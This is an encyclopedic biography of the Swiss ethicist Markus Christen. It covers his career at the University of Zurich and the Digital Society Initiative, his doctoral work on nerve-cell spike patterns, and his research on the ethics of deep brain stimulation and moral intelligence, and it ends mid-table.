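# Markus Christen: from neuroinformatics to ethics at the University of Zurich

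## Education, posts and present role

Markus Christen (born 1969) is a Swiss ethicist at the University of Zurich. He studied philosophy and natural science in Bern, then worked in journalism and public relations for about five years. He took his doctorate at ETH Zurich in neuroinformatics, which uses mathematics, computation and recordings from nerve cells to study how nervous systems process information. He then turned to ethics. He wrote first on patterns in nerve-cell firing, then on the ethics of brain stimulation and the measurement of moral competence, and later on the ethics of cybersecurity and automated decisions. He is managing director of the Digital Society Initiative (DSI), the university's cross-faculty centre for research, teaching and public debate on digital change. Since the summer of 2025 he has also been an honorary professor in the Faculty of Medicine.

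Most of the biography comes from two University of Zurich publications. *Markus Christen* is the CV he wrote for his staff page. *Difficult to Pigeonhole* is a portrait by Stöcklin, who interviewed him for the university's journal in 2018, when he was 49. The CV is better for dates, and the portrait is better for the years before his doctorate. Both rely largely on Christen's own account, but the university's lists and notices confirm the later stages of his career.

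### Bern, journalism and ETH Zurich

Christen comes from Biel, a town north-west of Bern. He studied at the University of Bern from 1989 to 1996, with philosophy as his main subject alongside physics, mathematics and biology. Swiss universities had not yet adopted bachelor's and master's degrees, and a full course of study usually ended with the licentiate (*Lizentiat*), which employers and universities now treat as equivalent to a master's. An older profile, the Digital Society Initiative's *Markus Christen*, lists the Bern degree as an MSc, presumably its equivalent in the current system.

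Before his doctorate, Christen worked as a project manager and science journalist from 1996 to 2001. According to Stöcklin, he wrote on science for several outlets and was an editor at the *Bieler Tagblatt*, his home town's daily newspaper, then joined a public relations firm in Bern, where he planned election campaigns and other projects. The older DSI profile also lists an investment boutique as an employer, without dates. In the same years he and some colleagues founded Pantaris, a "philosophy studio", and he set up the Bieler Philosophietage, a philosophy festival in Biel that was still running in 2018. He said in the portrait that his aim as a journalist was to bring scientific topics to a wide audience.

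In 2001 he began his doctorate at ETH Zurich, which he completed in 2006 with a thesis on the role of spike patterns, recurring timing patterns in a nerve cell's electrical pulses. *Christen, Markus 1969-*, an authority record in Index Theologicus, a library database for theology and religious studies, dates the dissertation to 2005 and its publication to 2006. Both dates are consistent with his CV, which lists the doctorate as 2001 to 2006.

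During his doctorate, Christen attended the 2002 summer school on complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies systems made of many interacting parts. In 2005 he was a predoctoral fellow at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin. The fellowship suited his neuroinformatics thesis, half of which was about the history of the comparison between brain and computer.

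### The move into ethics and the habilitation

Christen's first post after his doctorate, from 2007 to 2010, was as a postdoctoral researcher in a graduate programme for interdisciplinary ethics at the University of Zurich. His project was called "The neuroscientific investigation of the moral agent". As the title shows, he moved into ethics by asking what neuroscience had to do with people as bearers of moral responsibility. In 2011 and 2012 he was a visiting scholar in Darcia Narvaez's Moral Psychology Lab, in the psychology department of the University of Notre Dame in Indiana.

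His academic home in Zurich became the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine (IBME), where he prepared his habilitation. In German-speaking universities, this qualification after the doctorate gives the holder the right to teach a subject independently, known as the *venia legendi*. Candidates submit a second substantial body of research, which a faculty judges. Christen submitted his, *The Ethics of Neuromodulation-Induced Behavior Changes*, in the summer of 2014. According to a notice on the institute's University of Zurich web pages, he formally received the venia legendi in biomedical ethics in December 2015, though his CV gives only the year.

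The venia legendi carries the title of *Privatdozent* (PD), which has no close English counterpart and is more a licence to teach than a job. According to the University of Zurich's information for instructors, privatdozents have no duty to teach and no automatic claim to a course within a degree programme, but faculties must give them appropriate consideration when assigning courses. When Christen received the title, the university still checked periodically whether holders met the conditions for it. The revised University Statutes of 1 August 2017 ended that practice. According to the university's *Habilitations* page, the venia legendi has been permanent since then, including for those who, like Christen, already held it.

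### The professorship of 2025

Christen received an honorary professorship at the Faculty of Medicine in summer 2025, according to the Digital Society Initiative (DSI)'s *Warmest congratulations* (2025). Several university pages are out of date and still introduce him as "PD Dr. Markus Christen", including the older DSI profile, a near-identical entry on a health research site, and the DSI's *Markus Christen*.

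The university uses two English names for this title. *People*, the staff chapter of its annual report for 2025, lists Christen under "Appointments of Adjunct Professors". The German word, *Titularprofessor*, is more exact than either translation, because the holder receives a title. According to the university's *Professurenkategorien*, a guide to its categories of professor, the appointment gives the right to call oneself professor, lasts six years with the possibility of extension, and is not in itself tied to employment at the university. It also involves no *Berufungsverfahren*, the formal search by which the university fills its chairs. The DSI's news item also congratulated two of Christen's colleagues, Anikó Hannák on becoming associate professor and Titus Neupert on becoming full professor. Unlike his award, theirs were promotions to salaried professorships.

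It is still not a courtesy. The faculty's rules, the University of Zurich's *Verordnung über die Titularprofessur an der Medizinischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2021), ask for at least five years of independent research and teaching. Within the previous five years a candidate must have:

- won competitive outside grants repeatedly, as main applicant;
- published at least twelve original papers in peer-reviewed journals, at least six of them in a leading role;
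- supervised at least three completed master's or doctoral theses;
- taught at least 14 hours a year.

A promotions committee then gathers opinions, including at least one from an expert outside the university. The faculty assembly votes, and the university's Extended Executive Board makes the appointment. The committee may relax the publication count in justified cases, and the deputy dean may waive the proof of teaching, so the rules indicate the usual standard for the title, but Christen's own record can't be inferred from them. A Titularprofessor must teach 14 hours a year for the faculty. Titularprofessors who leave the university keep the title only if they show that they will continue research and teaching at the required level. Christen's first term runs until 2031 at the latest.

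The title of adjunct professor does not itself confer the right to supervise doctorates in one's own name (*Promotionsrecht*), which depends on separate doctoral regulations. Christen has this right and appears as "Prof. Dr. sc. nat.", which indicates a doctorate in the natural sciences, in the faculty's list of 11 May 2026, *Titularprofessorinnen und Titularprofessoren mit Promotionsrecht an der Medizinischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2026). The annual report names seventeen people who became adjunct professors in that faculty in 2025, and of them only Christen and André Euler are on the list.

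### Managing director of the Digital Society Initiative

Neither title comes with a post. Within the university, Christen is best known for his post at the DSI. The computer scientist Abraham Bernstein and nine colleagues, from all seven of the university's faculties, founded it in 2016 because they believed that digitalisation and its effects on society were not a problem for computer science alone. Christen was not among the founders, who were all professors, a title he did not hold in 2016. In *Zürcher Digital Society Initiative feiert Jubiläum* (2026), a trade-press report by Inside IT on the tenth anniversary, Bernstein recalls that it took a 30-minute conversation to win over the then rector, Michael Hengartner.

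The Digital Society Initiative (DSI) was launched on 14 September 2016 before more than 300 people, and Johann Schneider-Ammann, President of the Swiss Confederation, gave the opening speech. A pilot year followed. The University Council formally founded the DSI on 17 May 2017, according to the initiative's *History & Impact*, so both 2016 and 2017 appear as its founding year. The council made it "faculty-neutral", meaning that it belongs to no single faculty. Since January 2022 it has reported to the vice-president for research, according to a DSI planning document.

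Much of the DSI's work is bringing together people who already work elsewhere in the university. It funds "communities", groups of researchers from different disciplines who share a topic such as cybersecurity or law and AI, and it runs digital skills courses for students of any subject. Since 2021 it has held an annual Strategy Lab, a think tank that develops recommendations on a single topic, such as a legal framework for AI in 2021, disinformation in 2024 and quantum computing in 2025. Its Digital MasterClass, which began in the federal parliament in 2021, lets members discuss digital topics with researchers. In 2025 the DSI also held one for the Zurich cantonal parliament.

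Christen's title at the DSI, managing director (*Geschäftsführer*), is easy to confuse with that of its directors. The 2018 portrait mistakenly calls him "Head" of the DSI under a quotation. The directors are professors who sit on the DSI's board alongside their regular work. Claudia Witt, for example, is a full professor of medicine and runs an institute at the University Hospital (Digital Society Initiative, *Claudia Witt*). Since November 2022 the board has had a member from each of the seven faculties. Above it is a steering committee with representatives of the faculties and the university's executive board. A University of Zurich staff page lists Bernstein, Neupert and Witt as directors and Christen separately as managing director. Neupert has since handed his seat to Jan Dirk Wegner, in the summer of 2026 (Digital Society Initiative, 2026).

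The managing director heads the Digital Society Initiative's office. According to the Initiative, the office supports the board, keeps contact with the researchers and communities, and handles personnel, financial control, communication and events. It also coordinates the university's interdisciplinary courses in digital literacy. This administrative work suits Christen, who managed projects and wrote for the public before he became a researcher.

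It is less clear when he took the job, because his CV gives no date for it. He had it by 2018, when Stöcklin profiled him, and the library record cites a DSI team page from April 2019 for the same position. The DSI opened in September 2016, so he must have started within its first two years or so.

The DSI grew from 90 members at the end of 2016 to more than 1,000 in 2023 and about 1,400 in September 2025. At the anniversary event in November 2026, Inside IT reported about 1,600 members, including more than 300 professors, and 36 new professorships that had come out of the initiative. Membership requires little of a researcher and is open to people from other institutions, so the total describes a network rather than a staff. The new professorships are more telling because each needs money and a decision by the university, which agreed to fund the first 18 in 2018. Silvia Steiner, the canton's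 director of education, said at the event that the DSI had also inspired her to found a larger programme for digital research and teaching across the canton's universities. These accounts come from anniversary speeches, and Inside IT discloses that DSI researchers write columns for it, but the professorships are a matter of record. They are the achievement of the initiative and the university as a whole, not of the DSI's managing director.

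Christen, who told Stöcklin that he is academically "difficult to pigeonhole", has kept up research alongside the office. In 2018 he had desks at both the DSI and the IBME, where he led the Neuro-Ethics-Technology Research Group, and the IBME still lists him as an academic associate. He also leads the Digital Ethics Lab, which the DSI founded in 2019 to study ethical questions in cybersecurity, big data and artificial intelligence. Outside the university he has worked freelance under the label "BraInform". According to an undated entry on *Zur Person*, a University of Zurich continuing-education site, he also teaches professionals at several institutions in Zurich and Bern.

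## The doctoral thesis on patterns in nerve-cell firing

Neuroscientists commonly describe the brain as an information-processing device. In his doctoral thesis, *The Role of Spike Patterns in Neuronal Information Processing*, Christen (2006) asked what they mean by this. Researchers now assume that brains and digital computers process information in different ways, but they still speak of a neural "code" and neural "computation". Christen thought both concepts needed clarifying, and he approached them through the narrower concept of the spike pattern. A spike is a single pulse from a nerve cell, and a spike train is a sequence of spikes over time.

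The examiners covered both the scientific and the historical halves of the thesis. Rodney Douglas was the examiner. The co-examiners were Ruedi Stoop of the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich, who also supervised the thesis, and Michael Hagner, who held ETH's chair of science studies.

### How "information" entered brain research

Before anyone could look for a code in nerve signals, physiologists needed equipment that recorded single pulses reliably. *The Birth of Information in the Brain* covers that earlier stage, focusing on the interwar research of the Cambridge physiologist Edgar Adrian and the vacuum tube it relied on. Christen sketched this background, then concentrated on the 1940s to 1960s, when the vocabulary of neural coding came into use.

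Christen (2008) retold part of that history in a journal article, *Varieties of Publication Patterns in Neuroscience at the Cognitive Turn*. He writes that after the Second World War, a small group of mathematically minded scientists worked out what "processing information" could mean. They drew mainly on Claude Shannon's information theory and Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, both from 1948. Neuroscientists adopted the terms channel, code, noise and computation. These gave researchers a way to look at what happened between stimulus and response, which the behaviourists had declined to do.

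Cybernetics also influenced research methods. Wiener and Arturo Rosenblueth wrote in 1950 that the only fruitful ways to study people and animals were those that also worked on mechanical objects. The psychiatrist Warren McCulloch, who had published a mathematical model of nerve cells with Walter Pitts in 1943, helped establish the comparison between brain and computer. By 1968 Donald Perkel and Theodore Bullock could open a report on neural coding by stating that the nervous system's function is to process information, just as the heart's is to pump blood.

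To find out who had carried these ideas from field to field, Christen compared the attendance lists of 38 conferences, which contained 1,481 names. He defined the distance between two conferences as one minus the share of names on the longer list that also appeared on the shorter one. An algorithm then sorted the conferences into four groups: the Macy conferences on cybernetics (1946 to 1953), the meetings of the Neurosciences Research Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a theoretical group and a biological group. He picked out 32 people who had attended at least four conferences in at least two groups. McCulloch had attended the most conferences, and the British information theorist Donald MacKay had divided his attendance most evenly among the four groups.

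Christen used citation data only afterwards, for six of the 32. Citations alone would have been a poor guide. More than 40 per cent of McCulloch's were to the 1943 paper with Pitts, and most of those came decades later, when researchers on artificial neural networks adopted it as a founding text. The database held only 59 of the German cyberneticist Werner Reichardt's 126 publications, partly because it favoured English-language journals. The attendance lists have gaps too. Christen had only the contributors to the proceedings for eleven conferences, and he used no Soviet sources. He conceded that the four groups were largely the ones a historian would expect. The method did add a way to identify go-betweens that did not depend on their later fame.

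### Patterns, chance and Stoop's hypothesis

"Noise" is the most important term for the scientific half. A cell that fires 80 times a second will repeat many short sequences of intervals by accident, so a repeated sequence is not necessarily a pattern. Christen argued that calling something a pattern always involves a statistical hypothesis about what a non-pattern would look like. One common hypothesis is a Poisson process, in which spikes occur independently at a given average rate. Another common approach is to shuffle the real data and see how often the sequence still appears. The choice can affect whether a sequence counts as a pattern. For example, real cells cannot fire again for about a millisecond after a spike, so they depart from a Poisson process even if nothing else about their timing is orderly.

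Noise has a different role in the hypothesis that Christen set out to support, which Stoop and co-workers had developed. Stoop, v.d. Vyver and colleagues, in *Where noise and precision join forces*, a 2004 conference paper with Christen among its authors, lay it out in steps:

1. A cell in the cortex receives a great many small impulses from other cells. Added together, they average out to a nearly constant current.
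2. A constant current makes the cell fire rhythmically. Mathematically it is then on a limit cycle, a closed loop of states to which it returns after a small disturbance.
3. When one rhythmic cell acts on another, their rhythms tend to lock: the second cell settles into a sequence of intervals that repeats after one spike, or two, or three. The length of the repeat depends on the ratio of the two cells' own frequencies and on the strength of the connection.
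4. The currents reflect what the senses deliver, so the repeating sequence encodes the relation between two inputs. Two continuous quantities go in and a whole number comes out.

On this account, the background activity that others treat as noise drives the whole system. The evidence came from pyramidal cells, a common type of cortical neuron, in rat tissue. The group measured how a cell responds to regular pulses from a connected cell, calculated where locking should occur, and then gradually changed the frequencies. The cell's firing went through repeats of two, three, four and five, as calculated.

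The locking had been found with steady currents, which a living brain does not supply. In simulations, it survived when the common input to both cells varied either very fast or slowly. It broke down when the input varied at about the cell's own firing frequency, which, the group noted, is the condition experimenters tend to prefer. In an earlier paper, *Complex Spiking Behavior from Noise-Driven Neuron Interaction*, Stoop had expected the patterns to be observable in living cortex. But by 2004 Stoop and colleagues had found that when the input varies strongly, an observer who does not know the input cannot tell that the cells are locked. If that is right, a recording with no visible pattern does not count against the hypothesis, which makes the hypothesis much harder to test.

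Christen therefore derived five indirect predictions:

1. Only a minority of cortical neurons fire like a Poisson process.
2. The reliability of spike timing and of spike patterns differs between stages of the pathway along which the brain processes a stimulus.
3. When many neurons are recorded at once, groups with similar firing appear.
4. Three classes of neuron that earlier work had found appear again: those with uncorrelated firing, those with unstable patterns and those with stable ones.
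5. Patterns that probably result from computation are more stable than patterns that reflect features of a stimulus of no interest to the animal.

None of these predictions is unique to Stoop's hypothesis. Many other theories would also predict groups of similar neurons, or differences between early and late stages of vision. The predictions could have failed, so their success supports the hypothesis, but only modestly.

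### Three ways of finding patterns

The usual way to search for patterns is to choose a sequence of intervals, called a template, and count how often it occurs. The number of possible templates rises steeply with length. If each interval can take 20 values, there are 8,000 possible sequences of three intervals and 64 million of six. In *Fast spike pattern detection using the correlation integral*, Christen, Kern and colleagues (2004) proposed a faster statistical method. The correlation integral is the proportion of all pairs of points in a data set that lie closer together than a chosen distance. If each point stands for a short run of intervals, a repeated pattern produces an excess of very close pairs, so researchers do not have to guess the pattern beforehand. Avoiding such guesses was also the stated aim of *A Correlation Integral Based Method for Pattern Recognition in Series of Interspike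 Intervals*, by Christen, Kern and Stoop.

The second method, sequential superparamagnetic clustering, sorts spike trains into groups using an idea from the physics of magnets. Each spike train gets a "spin". Similar trains tend to align their spins, while a simulated temperature disrupts the alignment. Groups that hold together over a wide range of temperatures count as clusters. The algorithm then removes the densest cluster and starts again on the rest. The user sets a minimum cluster size and a minimum stability, but does not have to specify the number of clusters. The same algorithm sorted the conferences, and Christen later used clustering on moral vocabulary.

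Clustering needs a measure of how different two spike trains are, and here the third method comes in. Lempel-Ziv complexity, named after Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv, comes from data compression. The first step is to cut the recording into slices of one millisecond and write 1 for a slice with a spike and 0 for a slice without. The next is to read the string from left to right and end a phrase as soon as it differs from every earlier phrase. This is the 1978 variant, LZ-78. The irregular string below is an illustration from Christen, Kohn and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring spike pattern reliability with the Lempel–Ziv-distance*. The regular one, added for comparison, has the same number of spikes. (No cortical cell fires this fast for long, but the strings are short enough to check by hand.)

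| | Irregular train | Regular train |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 0011001010100111 | 0101010101010101 |
| Spikes | 8 | 8 |
| Phrases | 0, 01, 1, 00, 10, 101, 001, 11 | 0, 1, 01, 010, 10, 101, 0101 |
| Number of phrases, *c* | 8 | 7 |
| Complexity, *K* = (*c* log₂ *c*)/16 | 1.50 | 1.23 |

The two trains have the same firing rate, so counting spikes would not distinguish them. Their phrase counts do differ, but only slightly. Nagaraj and Balasubramanian (2016) likewise found, in *Dynamical Complexity of Short and Noisy Time Series*, that the older 1976 variant of the measure distinguishes only coarsely between very short binary strings. The difference between the two kinds of train is much clearer in longer recordings. An alternating string of 10,000 bits breaks into at most about 200 phrases, while a string of 10,000 coin tosses breaks into more than a thousand.

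Christen and colleagues compared two trains by the phrases they share. For trains *X* and *Y*, *K*(*X*|*Y*) is the complexity calculated from only the phrases of *X* that are missing from *Y*. The LZ-distance is the larger of *K*(*X*|*Y*)/*K*(*X*) and *K*(*Y*|*X*)/*K*(*Y*). It is 0 if the trains have the same phrases and 1 if they have none in common. In the example, the irregular train has three phrases that the regular one lacks (00, 001 and 11), and the regular train has two that the irregular one lacks. The ratios are 0.20 and 0.10, so the distance is 0.20.

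In the 1976 variant, a new phrase must differ from every earlier substring, and the irregular string yields six phrases instead of eight. Christen, Ott and Stoop tested both variants on model data in *Spike train clustering using a Lempel-Ziv distance measure*. The 1976 variant needed less data to reach a stable value. But under it, two trains with the same rhythm that differed only by a jitter of one millisecond were as far apart as two random trains. The three researchers chose LZ-78 because it handles noise better and is quicker to compute.

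The advantage of the LZ-distance is that two trains can be close even if the same pattern occurs at different times in each. Christen and colleagues built 25 artificial trains with nearly equal firing rates, in five classes, each with its own repeating sequence scattered among random spikes. Clustering with the LZ-distance recovered all five classes, while clustering with a standard measure based on spikes that occur at the same moment recovered none.

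### Results on real recordings

The same paper deals with the subject of the second prediction. Its data came from earlier experiments at New York University, in which anaesthetised macaques saw moving gratings. They cover 32 neurons from three stages of the visual system: the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between eye and cortex; the primary visual cortex, with its "simple" and "complex" cells; and area MT, a later stage. For each neuron, the group calculated the average distance between its responses to repeats of the same stimulus and compared it with the average distance between Poisson trains at the same rate. The further a neuron's average was from the Poisson value, the more reliable they called the neuron.

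Simple cells scored highest for timing and MT neurons highest for patterns, while complex cells were close to Poisson on both. These differences between stages fit the prediction. The MT result is less clear than it looks, however, because the group counted departures from randomness in either direction. Some neurons' responses, especially in MT, were less alike than random trains would be, which is a strange thing to count as reliability. The authors suggested that MT neurons perform different computations on different trials and so produce different patterns. That is possible, but the test is lenient if responses that are unusually similar and responses that are unusually different both count in favour of the hypothesis. The geniculate neurons also had only two or three trials per stimulus. The authors described their findings as compatible with the theory and asked for further experiments.

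A recording of 64 neurons in a rat's olfactory bulb is relevant to the third prediction. Christen and colleagues found that the neurons grouped by firing rate before the rat smelled an odour. The groups no longer followed the rate during the odour, so the clustering had detected a change in spike timing.

Christen reported in the thesis that all five predictions held. He acknowledged that other researchers had collected the data for other purposes, and that "external reasons" had ruled out a proper experimental test of Stoop's hypothesis. He called the results indications in its favour and described the experiments that should follow. The thesis came out as a 264-page paperback in 2012, according to a bookseller's record of Christen (2012). The paper by Christen and colleagues on the distance measure has 17 citations in Scopus, according to one university's record.

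### Brette's objection and later work on spike timing

A more basic doubt is what such measurements can establish. Neuroscientists have long argued over whether the brain uses the rate at which cells fire or the timing of individual spikes. Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, objects that both sides usually take the position of an outside observer and check whether rate or timing varies with the stimulus. Blood oxygen in the visual cortex also varies with the orientation of a bar on a screen, but nobody concludes from this that the brain computes with oxygen. Brette argues that the question is which quantity has a causal role in the activity of other neurons.

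This is a serious objection to the thesis's evidence. The LZ-distance is a tool for an outside observer, and a pattern it detects in MT may have no effect on any other cell. Brette also points out that irregular intervals are equally compatible with rate-based and timing-based theories, so the first prediction, on Poisson firing, cannot decide between them. Stoop's hypothesis holds up better because it describes how one cell's spikes change when another cell fires. This is the kind of causal claim Brette wants, and the experiments on rat cells tested it by intervening. Brette himself favors timing, and he sees almost no empirical or theoretical support for treating the rate as the basis of computation.

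Later work has strengthened the case that spikes can be precise. Grimaldi, Gruel and colleagues (2022), in *Precise spiking motifs in neurobiological and neuromorphic data*, review the evidence, some of it older than the thesis. In one well-known experiment, a cortical cell that repeatedly received the same constant current fired at different moments on each trial, but its spikes were highly reproducible when it received the same fluctuating current each time. As further evidence, they note that a macaque can respond to an image in about 200 milliseconds, after some ten stages of processing, which leaves time for very few spikes at each stage. Neuroscience News' *How the brain finds order amidst chaos* describes a detailed simulation of rat cortex in which the network was noisy and chaotic, yet a weak input from the thalamus could produce spikes reliable to the millisecond.

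Methods for finding patterns have also moved from single spike trains to large numbers of neurons recorded together. *Detection and Evaluation of Spatio-Temporal Spike Patterns in Massively Parallel Spike Train Data with SPADE* (2017) compares two ways of separating real patterns from chance sequences. A test of statistical significance performed best overall. Christen's point about the non-pattern also applies to this work.

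The brain does not necessarily use precisely timed spikes, and such spikes need not come from locked limit cycles. *Behavioural correlates of combinatorial versus temporal features of odour codes* shows that, in insects, an odour could make neurons fire in or out of synchrony, depending on how new it was compared with the previous smell. The combination of active neurons represented the odour robustly either way, so identifying it did not require a fixed pattern in time.

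## Brain stimulation and the measurement of moral competence

In his thesis, Christen asked what patterns in nerve-cell firing mean. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), doctors change those patterns by sending electrical pulses to chosen brain regions through implanted electrodes. The treatment is based on the assumption that some neurological and psychiatric illnesses come from faulty activity in a particular network of nerve cells. By 2017, Christen had been writing about DBS for several years with Sabine Müller of the Charité hospital in Berlin. In *The Clinical and Ethical Practice of Neuromodulation*, a collection of papers they edited, Christen and Müller (2017) put the number of DBS patients over thirty years at more than 130,000, most of them with movement disorders.

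Christen came to the subject through empirical ethics, which uses data on how people judge and act in its arguments. Such data can show which problems arise in practice, how often they arise, and whether a remedy works, though they can't settle whether a patient should keep a treatment. Christen applied this approach first to deep brain stimulation (DBS) and then to the broader question of which abilities people need to act morally.

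### How stimulation can change behaviour

A surgeon places the electrodes below the cortex, and a battery-powered stimulator supplies one to five volts. In *Gezielte Veränderung der Persönlichkeit mittels Hirneingriff und Würdeschutz*, a set of workshop slides on personality change through brain interventions, Christen (2016) explains that researchers chose the targets based partly on older operations that destroyed small areas of tissue, and increasingly on knowledge of how networks of nerve cells carry out brain functions. Christen considered the operation comparatively safe, though a surgeon has to replace the battery from time to time. Doctors can adjust the settings afterwards, whereas the older operations destroyed tissue permanently.

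In Parkinson's disease, a common target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure with circuits for mood and motivation as well as movement, so current that relieves stiffness can also make a patient more impulsive or more apathetic. The cause of such changes is hard to identify because Parkinson's drugs can themselves lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or sexual behaviour, and doctors often reduce the dose after surgery. According to Christen's slides, about 14 per cent of Parkinson's patients have impulse-control problems, and about 40 per cent do with certain drugs. Neither figure is a rate for DBS, after which such problems can get worse or better.

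Christen's habilitation, *The Ethics of Neuromodulation-Induced Behavior Changes*, is about changes in moral and social behaviour. Most brain interventions do not target such behaviour but may alter it as a side effect. Christen argued that moral behaviour is a social phenomenon, so an ethical assessment has to extend beyond the individual patient. If he is right, consent should cover possible changes in behaviour as well as the risks of surgery. Reducing tremor is not a sufficient treatment goal if the patient's family breaks up, and doctors who follow up only with the patient may miss changes that a spouse has noticed.

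### The painter who refused an adjustment

In 2016 Christen presented a test case at the annual meeting of the AEM, a German society for medical ethics. He created its fictional patient, Mr X, by combining published cases with clinicians' experience.

X has had Parkinson's for about ten years. Drugs worked well at first, but it became harder to avoid involuntary movements, and he grew depressed and apathetic. His wife gradually cut back her job to nurse him. After deep brain stimulation he feels reborn. He returns to oil painting, an old hobby, and soon organises his first exhibition. He also starts going out alone at night, and his wife finds strip clubs and expensive restaurants on his credit card bill. X says he has to catch up on the life he missed. He concedes that the stimulation is "somehow" influencing his new desires, but he refuses any change to the settings, even when his wife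 calculates that they will both soon be ruined.

Adjusting the settings might restore his self-control and leave the painting intact, or it might end the painting and return him to apathy. If the doctors leave the settings alone, someone may still be able to limit the damage, for example by taking away his credit card. Otherwise his wife must either leave him or share her life with her "new" husband.

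Christen made a first assessment with the four principles that medical ethicists commonly use. Autonomy favours continuing: X probably has the capacity to decide, and Christen thought it hard to maintain that the device was controlling him. So does beneficence, because other people value the painting too. The case for adjustment comes from the duty to avoid harm, since his wife is losing money and perhaps her marriage, and from justice, since the public will pay if X ends up on welfare. Christen saw the same conflict in the German constitution, which protects the free development of one's personality only as long as it does not violate the rights of others. (He added that he was no constitutional lawyer.)

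He sided with X. He argued that people have the right to ruin themselves financially, and that society accepts both divorce and welfare. In his view, doctors should encourage X to try ways of reducing the harm, but the choice remains X's.

This verdict depends on X's capacity, which is the hardest thing to judge here. Even mild mania can distort a person's sense of risk, so the stimulation may be affecting X's judgement when he refuses to change it. The verdict also fits poorly with the habilitation, because one would expect an ethics that looks beyond the individual to offer X's wife more than the option of divorce. X is ruining her as well as himself, and she has not agreed to it.

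Christen would rather have dealt with the problem before the operation, through a "Ulysses contract". Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he later begged for release. Similarly, a patient could agree in advance that doctors may turn down the stimulation over his later objections. Christen doubted that such a contract would bind X, because the harm to others was probably too small to stop him from going back on it.

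Scholars also disagree about whether the person bound by such a contract is the same person who signed it. Müller and colleagues defend the existing legal practice, which treats a living human being as one person throughout. They argue that this practice benefits patients by letting them exercise their autonomy. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, objects that this assumes the point in dispute. On psychological theories of identity, someone who has lost enough memories, intentions and beliefs is no longer the person who signed, so the contract can't benefit the signer.

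The objection is sound, but it hardly affects X. According to Derek Parfit's theory, the best-known psychological one, someone remains the same person as long as he keeps, from day to day, at least half as many psychological connections as nearly everyone does. Pugh thinks it highly unlikely that DBS would push a patient below that threshold. But it can change a patient's "narrative" identity, meaning the values, desires and other traits that make him who he is. X is still the man who signed, but his priorities are different, and the dispute is over whether the earlier ones should count for more.

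### Surveys and a count of 7,000 papers

Christen also collected data on how doctors use DBS. For *Current status and future challenges of deep brain stimulation in Switzerland*, Christen and Müller (2012) surveyed the Swiss centres and ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds to identify areas of agreement. They found seven facilities and about 850 to 1,050 patients.

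Two international surveys followed, one of 113 experts and one of 135 centres. Patients' fears of side effects did not match how often those effects occurred, which is a problem for informed consent. The researchers also found a significant gap in patients' satisfaction and noted that doctors were trying DBS for some conditions in which the experts rated the chances of success as poor. They recommended better quality assurance and more care in recruiting patients and ensuring they have alternatives.

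Ineichen and Christen (2015) used the largest data set, the titles and abstracts of more than 7,000 papers from 1991 to 2014, in *Analyzing 7000 texts on deep brain stimulation*. They chose terms for the main topics, such as illnesses, brain targets, side effects and technology, and counted how often two topics appeared in the same text. Ethics had its strongest links with Parkinson's disease, which appears in 3,544 of the texts, and with psychosurgery, which appears in 52. Next came personality, psychosocial matters, side effects and hardware. Ethics terms appeared with the subthalamic nucleus in 14 per cent of the possible cases and with the globus pallidus, another DBS target, in 3 per cent.

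Some of these results are hard to interpret. Papers on depression seldom mentioned negative effects, which could mean that there were few or that authors did not report them. In their 2017 editorial, Christen and Müller note that ethics had a stronger link to hardware than to impulsivity or to death and suicide. They infer that bioethicists may underestimate the hardware's ethical problems, but the link could equally mean that authors already treat hardware as an ethical matter.

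### The dispute over personality changes

A count of papers shows what researchers discuss, which may differ from what happens to patients. Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen criticised the whole field on these grounds in 2018. Ineichen had analysed the 7,000 texts with Christen. According to the abstract on the website of the University of Zurich's ethics institute, the three reviewed more than 1,535 articles for evidence that DBS changes personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy or self. More and more theoretical papers mentioned such changes, but few first-hand studies supported them, and much of the evidence came from single case reports. The three suspected a "speculative neuroethics bubble". They still regarded the possible changes as a critical ethical concern and called for better instruments to detect them.

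The journal *Neuroethics* gathered the replies in a special issue. Jonathan Pugh and four colleagues were willing, as their title put it, to deflate the bubble but not to burst it. Robyn Bluhm and Laura Cabrera objected that "it's not just counting that counts". Others contributed their own data, including Philip Mosley and colleagues, whose qualitative study of psychiatric symptoms after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus in Parkinson's patients was titled "Woe betides anybody who tries to turn me down". Mr X could have said the same, so at least his refusal is realistic.

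In the 2020 paper, Pugh accepts for the sake of argument that the evidence was limited. Patients in interview studies from the early 2000s had reported that they no longer recognised themselves after DBS. The cause might have been the stimulation, the progress of the disease, or the "burden of normality" (the difficulty of adjusting to life without severe symptoms). Pugh argues that such a change can matter morally even if nobody knows the cause, though it may matter more if the device is responsible.

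Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2020) answered their critics in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, sorting the replies into those that clarified the concepts, those that added evidence and those that criticised the review itself. They insisted that the question had to be answered with valid and replicable data. They also warned that if patients delay or refuse an implant because of unsubstantiated claims, the researchers who made those claims bear great responsibility. That is a fair point, but patients who agree to an implant without any warning can also be harmed. They agreed with their critics that the field needs reliable ways to measure complex changes and to find out whether DBS alone causes them.

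The objection applies only partly to Christen's own claims. His habilitation is about changes in behaviour, and compulsive gambling is easier to establish than a new personality. On his 2016 slides he noted that only single case reports described new artistic expression or musical taste after DBS. That year he also published a paper with Ineichen and Heide Baumann-Vogel on the search for reliable instruments to assess personality-related changes, two years before the review called for them. The objection does apply to conclusions drawn from Mr X. His case is a composite of striking cases, which is useful for testing principles but does not show how often doctors will meet such a patient. Bluhm and colleagues go further and argue that cases with mania raise different kinds of concern from those that DBS patients typically face.

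### Moral intelligence

Determining whether a treatment has changed a person's moral behaviour requires an account of what that behaviour consists of. Christen and the psychologist Carmen Tanner developed one and published it in 2013 in a volume on empirically informed ethics that Christen co-edited. They define moral intelligence, named by analogy with emotional intelligence, as the set of skills people need to align their behaviour with the moral ends they have set themselves.

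Christen, Faller and colleagues (2014), in *Outlining a Serious Moral Games in Bioethics*, describe its five components and what a video game would need in order to address each of them:

| Component | Meaning | What a game needs |
|---|---|---|
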